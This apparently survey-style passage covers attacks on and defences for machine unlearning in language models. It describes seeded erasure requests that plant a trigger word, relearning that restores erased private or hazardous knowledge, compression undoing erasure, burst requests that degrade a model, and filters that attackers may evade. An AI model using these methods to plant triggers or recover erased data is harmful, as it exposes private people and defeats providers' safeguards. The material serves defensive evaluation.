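The damaged model scores 0.765 on a test that uses only clean questions, which is 0.110 too high. The model that unlearned the honest request scores 0.734, so a provider comparing only clean scores would pick the damaged model.

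On a sample of real prompts, the seeded model's average score falls below the honest model's only when more than about 6% of the prompts contain the word. At 2%, the seeded model would score higher on average. Even at 20%, its average is only 0.078 lower, so it would pass a rule that allowed a drop of 0.1. The provider should therefore report separate scores for prompts with and without each word. It can then use its own logs to estimate how many people a failure would affect.

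### Knowledge, reasoning, fluency and forgetting

Paired questions find cues, but unlearning can also damage abilities regardless of the wording, and a knowledge test alone can miss this damage. In *FIT to Forget*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) used gradient ascent with a KL penalty to make a 14-billion-parameter model forget 300 items one after another. The model still scored 68% on MMLU, compared with 80% for a reference model that had learned only the retained items. On GSM8K, a set of multi-step arithmetic word problems, it scored 0%, compared with 85% for the reference model. A release test should therefore include some problems that need reasoning.

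To test fluency, Peleg and colleagues give each model 500 general instructions and measure how often it repeats the same two- and three-word sequences. They also have another language model compare 100 of the answers with the original model's. In their tests of the forgotten topic, several unlearned models answered questions about real people with gibberish or with false and damaging claims, so somebody needs to read the answers as well as score them.

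The release test must also check that the model has forgotten what the request legitimately asked it to forget. Peleg and colleagues count a fact as forgotten only if no version of the question brings it out. They ask for the fact directly, ask which topic it belongs to, and ask indirectly without naming the topic, each in many wordings. One language model wrote the training questions and another wrote the test questions, so that a model could not pass by recognising a style. After the unlearning method RMU was used to remove facts about the Challenger disaster, a model revealed only 4% of them on an older test but all of them on the stricter one.

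The provider should test the version of the model that users will receive. Companies often compress a model by rounding its parameters to a few bits each, which can restore the erased data because unlearning changes most parameters very little. In an example from Xu and colleagues, a parameter moved from 2.301 to 2.413, but 4-bit compression rounds both values to 2.286. By the same reasoning, compression might also remove the cue that a seeded request planted, so test results for one version do not carry over to the other.

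### Fine-tuning the damaged model on clean data

If a model fails, a little more training might repair it. Neural networks tend to forget old associations as they learn new material, so further fine-tuning on clean data might make the model forget that "please" is a cue. Ren and colleagues tested this on the models that had unlearned a seeded request for 10% of TOFU, fine-tuning them on another synthetic dataset about fake books and authors. The table compares the scores before and after the extra training.

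| Model and method | Trigger utility, before | Trigger utility, after | Recall of erased data, before | Recall of erased data, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, GD | 0.160 | 0.658 | 0.008 | 0.358 |
| Llama, NPO | 0.217 | 0.221 | 0.225 | 0.310 |
| Llama, IDK | 0.164 | 0.731 | 0.029 | 0.362 |
| Llama, average | 0.180 | 0.537 | 0.087 | 0.343 |
| Mistral, GD | 0.056 | 0.192 | 0.002 | 0.323 |
| Mistral, NPO | 0.012 | 0.002 | 0.068 | 0.368 |
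| Mistral, IDK | 0.192 | 0.444 | 0.027 | 0.220 |
| Mistral, average | 0.087 | 0.213 | 0.032 | 0.304 |

The results behind the averages that Ren and colleagues report differ widely by method. On Llama, the repair brought GD nearly back to its level after an honest request (0.683) and raised IDK well above its level after an honest request (0.496). It did nothing for NPO on either model. Recall of the erased data rose in all six cases, so with NPO the provider would lose some of the erasure and still have a model that fails on polite questions. Scope-aware unlearning, which is applied during unlearning rather than afterwards, did better on both models, with average trigger utility of 0.671 and 0.262 and recall of 0.161 and 0.014.

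The rise in recall probably overstates how many private facts came back. One TOFU answer takes 22 words to give an author's full name, and the first 19 mostly restate the question. A model that wrote the same sentence with the wrong name would reveal nothing and still score 0.86 on recall. Fine-tuning on other invented authors teaches a model to write this kind of sentence. Testing whether the facts themselves return requires checking the answers for particular names.

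### Why harmless training brings erased facts back

Researchers call this effect relearning, and it can restore forgotten names. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, used gradient ascent to make a small model forget ten TOFU authors. They then fine-tuned it on some of the forgotten question-answer pairs, leaving out every pair that mentioned one chosen book by each author. After light unlearning, the model recovered the missing titles more than 70% of the time. More unlearning steps made the titles harder to recover.

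In another of their experiments, public information was enough to recover unlearned knowledge. They took a 7-billion-parameter model that had unlearned hazardous biology and cybersecurity, and fine-tuned it on general paragraphs that did not answer the test questions. Another language model graded the fine-tuned model's answers from 1 to 10.

| Unlearning method (with LoRA) | Before unlearning | After unlearning | After relearning |
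|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 5.92 | 1.67 | 5.20 |
| GD | 5.92 | 1.09 | 5.20 |
| NPO | 5.92 | 1.00 | 5.08 |

They explain this with a small experiment on lists of English first names that included the pair "Anthony Mark". They trained a model until it had memorised the lists, then made it unlearn them until it never produced the pair. Next, they fine-tuned it on the beginnings of the same lists, cut off at "Anthony". As "Anthony" became more likely again, so did "Mark", although the new training text did not include the pair. After 17 steps, the model completed the pair in all 100 test prompts if the original lists contained it seven times, in 23 if they contained it three times, and in none if they contained it once.

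The forget loss does not break the links between words, so a model that recovers the start of a sequence can also recover the rest.

#### Which training text is dangerous

A provider repairing a model wants clean data that won't bring back what was erased. The *BLUR* benchmark found that training on text about the same topic as the erased data brought back the most of it. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) attribute much of that finding to the experiment's design, which gave larger relearning sets more training steps. When they gave every set the same number of steps, the advantage of same-topic text largely disappeared. In a test on Harry Potter text, meaningless filler brought back about as much as passages about the characters.

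They propose that the form of the sentences matters more. To measure it, they count the single-character edits d that turn one string into another:

$$\text{Sim}(s_1, s_2) = 1 - \frac{d(s_1, s_2)}{\max(|s_1|, |s_2|)}$$

For "cat" and "cart", one edit is enough and the longer word has four letters, so the similarity is 0.75.

They then made Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) forget ten TOFU authors and tried to recover the authors' full names by having the model relearn from either other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born, or questions asking for the full names of different authors. The full-name questions were closer in form to the target questions (0.45 against 0.23) and consistently brought back more of the forgotten names. In one case, with gradient ascent, the questions about the same authors recovered nothing even after many steps, while the full-name questions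 needed only a few.

The list experiment by Hu and colleagues fits this account fairly well. Japanese text ending in "Anthony" recovered the pair only 9% of the time, no better than gibberish, even though it contained the word the model needed. Lists of English women's names, which have the right form but the wrong content, recovered it 20% of the time. English text ending in "Anthony" recovered it every time.

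Yoon and colleagues trace the return of unlearned names to stock phrases in the answers, such as "The full name of the author is". During unlearning, the model's error rose more on these phrases than on the names that followed. Unlearning thus suppressed the sentence pattern but only partly suppressed the names, so a little training on the same pattern brought them back.

If they are right, the dataset in the repair experiment was close to the worst possible choice, because questions about fake authors have the same form as the erased ones. Repairing the model with ordinary prose might bring back less of the erased data. But to stop "please" from working as a cue, the provider probably has to train on polite questions, which resemble the seeded questions in the forget set. A repair aimed at the trigger word could therefore bring back more of the private data than a general repair.

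Rewording the forget set before unlearning avoids part of this problem. Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite each question in several different structures. After 50 steps of gradient ascent on the reworded set, relearning no longer recovered any names. The model also needed fewer steps to forget, and its average score on retained authors was 0.31 instead of 0.16. They worked with honest requests, but the result gives providers another reason to reword requests, besides removing an attacker's phrasing.

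Hu and colleagues warn that testing only the unlearned model may give a false sense of security. Before release, a provider can also test for relearning by briefly fine-tuning a copy of the model on harmless text and asking it about the erased data again. This matters most if the provider publishes the parameters or lets customers fine-tune the model. Yoon and colleagues point out that a fine-tuning service can block training data about a sensitive topic more easily than data that only shares sentence structure with text on that topic.

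### Returning to a saved model

A provider that saved a copy of the model before unlearning can discard the damaged version and go back to that copy. This undoes everything the seeded request did, including harm that no test found, and avoids extra training, which could bring back erased data. But the saved copy still contains the data that later requests asked to have erased, so the provider must repeat those erasures before releasing the model.

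Suppose the provider saves a copy of the model after every 20 requests, and after request 60 it discovers that request 47 was seeded. It returns to the copy from request 40 and repeats the 19 other requests made since then, 41 to 46 and 48 to 60. A copy of a model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 16 GB at two bytes per parameter, so 300 copies would need about 4.8 TB. The largest commercial models would need much more storage.

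If a batch of requests damaged the model and the provider doesn't know which one was responsible, it can return to the saved copy, unlearn half of the batch and run the paired test. If the fault appears, the provider repeats this with that half split in two, and otherwise with the other half split in two. A batch of 64 takes six rounds and 63 unlearned requests in total, about as much work as repeating the batch once. The search assumes that a single request caused the damage. Repeated runs of the same request can also give very different results, particularly with GD, so the provider should test each half more than once.

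Saved models also conflict with the purpose of erasure, because each copy still contains data that later requesters wanted erased. A provider could keep the copies offline and delete them after a fixed period, but it could then no longer undo damage discovered after that. The provider also still has an obligation to the person who made the seeded request, whose document may contain real private facts. It can put those facts back in the queue with a forget set it has built itself.

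Each erasure request changes a model that earlier requests have already changed. If the provider removes one request and repeats the others, the later ones start from a different model. The final model will also be different, so the provider has to run the release test again.

### Many requests in a row

A service that accepts erasure requests all year faces another danger, because each update adds to the damage from earlier ones. *FIT to Forget* describes an attack in which someone poses as an ordinary user and sends a rapid burst of requests, and the repeated updates ruin the model for everyone. The attacker needs no access to the model's internals. The requests in the paper's experiments contain no seeded words.

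Xu and colleagues created 600 synthetic items (personal profiles, imitation copyrighted works and text such as rumours) and trained models on all of them. The models then had to forget 300 items, one at a time. The reference is a model trained only on the retained items, and the utility score is

$$\max\!\left(0,\; 1 - \left|\frac{R}{R_{\text{ref}}} - 1\right|\right)$$

where R combines three measures of how well the model reproduces the retained items, and $R_{\text{ref}}$ is the same figure for the reference. If R is 0.6 and the reference scores 0.8, the utility is 0.75.

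The FIT method has three parts. It first filters each request for repetition by splitting the text into chunks and comparing each one with everything in earlier requests. If a chunk closely resembles an earlier one, FIT measures how much the model's loss on the whole request changes without it. FIT drops the chunk if the change is small, because the chunk adds nothing new, and keeps it if the change is large, because it carries new information, as when "My name is Alice" follows "My name is Bob".

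FIT then measures how sensitive the model's loss is to the remaining text. It uses an aggressive unlearning method for requests with low sensitivity, NPO for the middle range, and NPO with a KL penalty for the most sensitive. Finally, it switches off each layer in turn, measures how much the loss on the request changes, and updates only the quarter of the layers with the largest change.

The table shows the utility of Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) as requests accumulate, then its percentage scores on two general tests after the last request.

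| Method | 60 requests | 120 | 180 | 240 | 300 | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 66.0 | 58.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 24.4 | 0.0 |
| GD | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 62.2 | 47.1 |
| NPO | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 58.4 | 50.8 |
| NPO with KL | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 61.2 | 53.0 |
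| FIT | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 65.6 | 57.0 |

Gradient ascent had destroyed the model by the first checkpoint. With FIT, the model lost utility early and then held steady, and it kept almost all of its general ability. When Xu and colleagues used one unlearning method throughout instead of choosing one for each request, utility after 300 requests fell to 0.07 and the GSM8K score to 14.1, while MMLU fell only to 62.4. Without the filter, the final utility was 0.63. These results may not hold for a commercial service, because the largest model had 14 billion parameters and the stream of requests was fixed in advance.

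Xu and colleagues justify the filter by arguing that when many requests overlap, the updates add up on the shared words and push the probability of those common words towards zero. An attacker can create this overlap on purpose by seeding requests with common text. FIT might not remove it, because a polite question about a new private fact would pass the loss test with "please" still in the chunk. The filter also requires a record of earlier requests, which contains the text that people asked the provider to erase.

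The provider could easily add running word counts across requests. Suppose one ordinary question in twenty contains "please", and an attacker spreads 132 questions containing the word over 44 requests of 20 questions each. Each request then has three such questions where the provider expects one, which is weak evidence of an attack. Over all 44 requests, the provider would expect 44 and find 132, an excess of about 13 standard deviations. These counts do not reveal anyone's private facts, so the provider can keep them after deleting the documents.

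The release test must also compare each model with the original, not only with the one before it. If every request removes 0.5% of the remaining utility, each step looks harmless, but only 61% is left after 100 requests. A provider can slow this decline, and reduce the effect of a burst of requests, by limiting how many it accepts from one person and processing them in batches.

### Filters outside the model

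A provider can also leave the parameters unchanged and block answers about the erased data with a separate program. Xu and colleagues describe *CURaTE*, which compares each prompt with earlier erasure requests and refuses to answer if any are related. Erasure takes effect at once, the effects of successive requests do not accumulate in the parameters, and the provider can undo a bad request by deleting one entry.

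However, the filter may learn the seeded words too. If a provider trains a classifier on a seeded forget set, with ordinary questions as the contrast, "please" is a good predictor of forget material in that data, just as it is during unlearning. A filter that compares whole sentences runs a similar risk, since "Could you please tell me where the Eiffel Tower is?" is phrased much like a polite question about where an author was born. ECO, which relies on such a classifier, already tended to refuse whole mixed prompts after honest requests. Xu and colleagues also report that detectors lose much of their accuracy when the forget and retain sets overlap, and seeding with common words creates that overlap.

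Small errors add up here as well. Suppose each entry in a filter wrongly blocks one ordinary prompt in 1,000, and the errors are independent. With 300 entries, the share of ordinary prompts that at least one entry blocks is

$$1 - 0.999^{300} \approx 0.26$$

The provider can run the same paired questions on the filter and compare how often it refuses with and without each common word. If the filter fails, it is easier to repair than a model, because the provider can retrain it on polite questions about other subjects without any risk that the model relearns the erased text.

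A filter that looks only for the requester's name would ignore "please". It would also miss indirect questions, such as those in which Peleg and colleagues refer to the Challenger disaster by its date. The provider could also check the model's answers for the private facts, but the filter would then have to store those facts.

The main weakness of any outside filter is that the data stays in the model. Anyone who obtains the parameters can run the model without the filter, so the method suits only providers that keep their parameters private. Even then, users may find wordings that get past the filter. Hu and colleagues suggest prompt filters as a simple defence against relearning but did not test one, and they expect an attacker could combine relearning with prompts written to evade the filter.

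A filter may be most useful as a temporary measure. A provider that has found a seeded request can restore the earlier model at once and use a filter to cover the honest requests whose unlearning it must redo. It can remove each entry from the filter once the unlearned model passes its tests.
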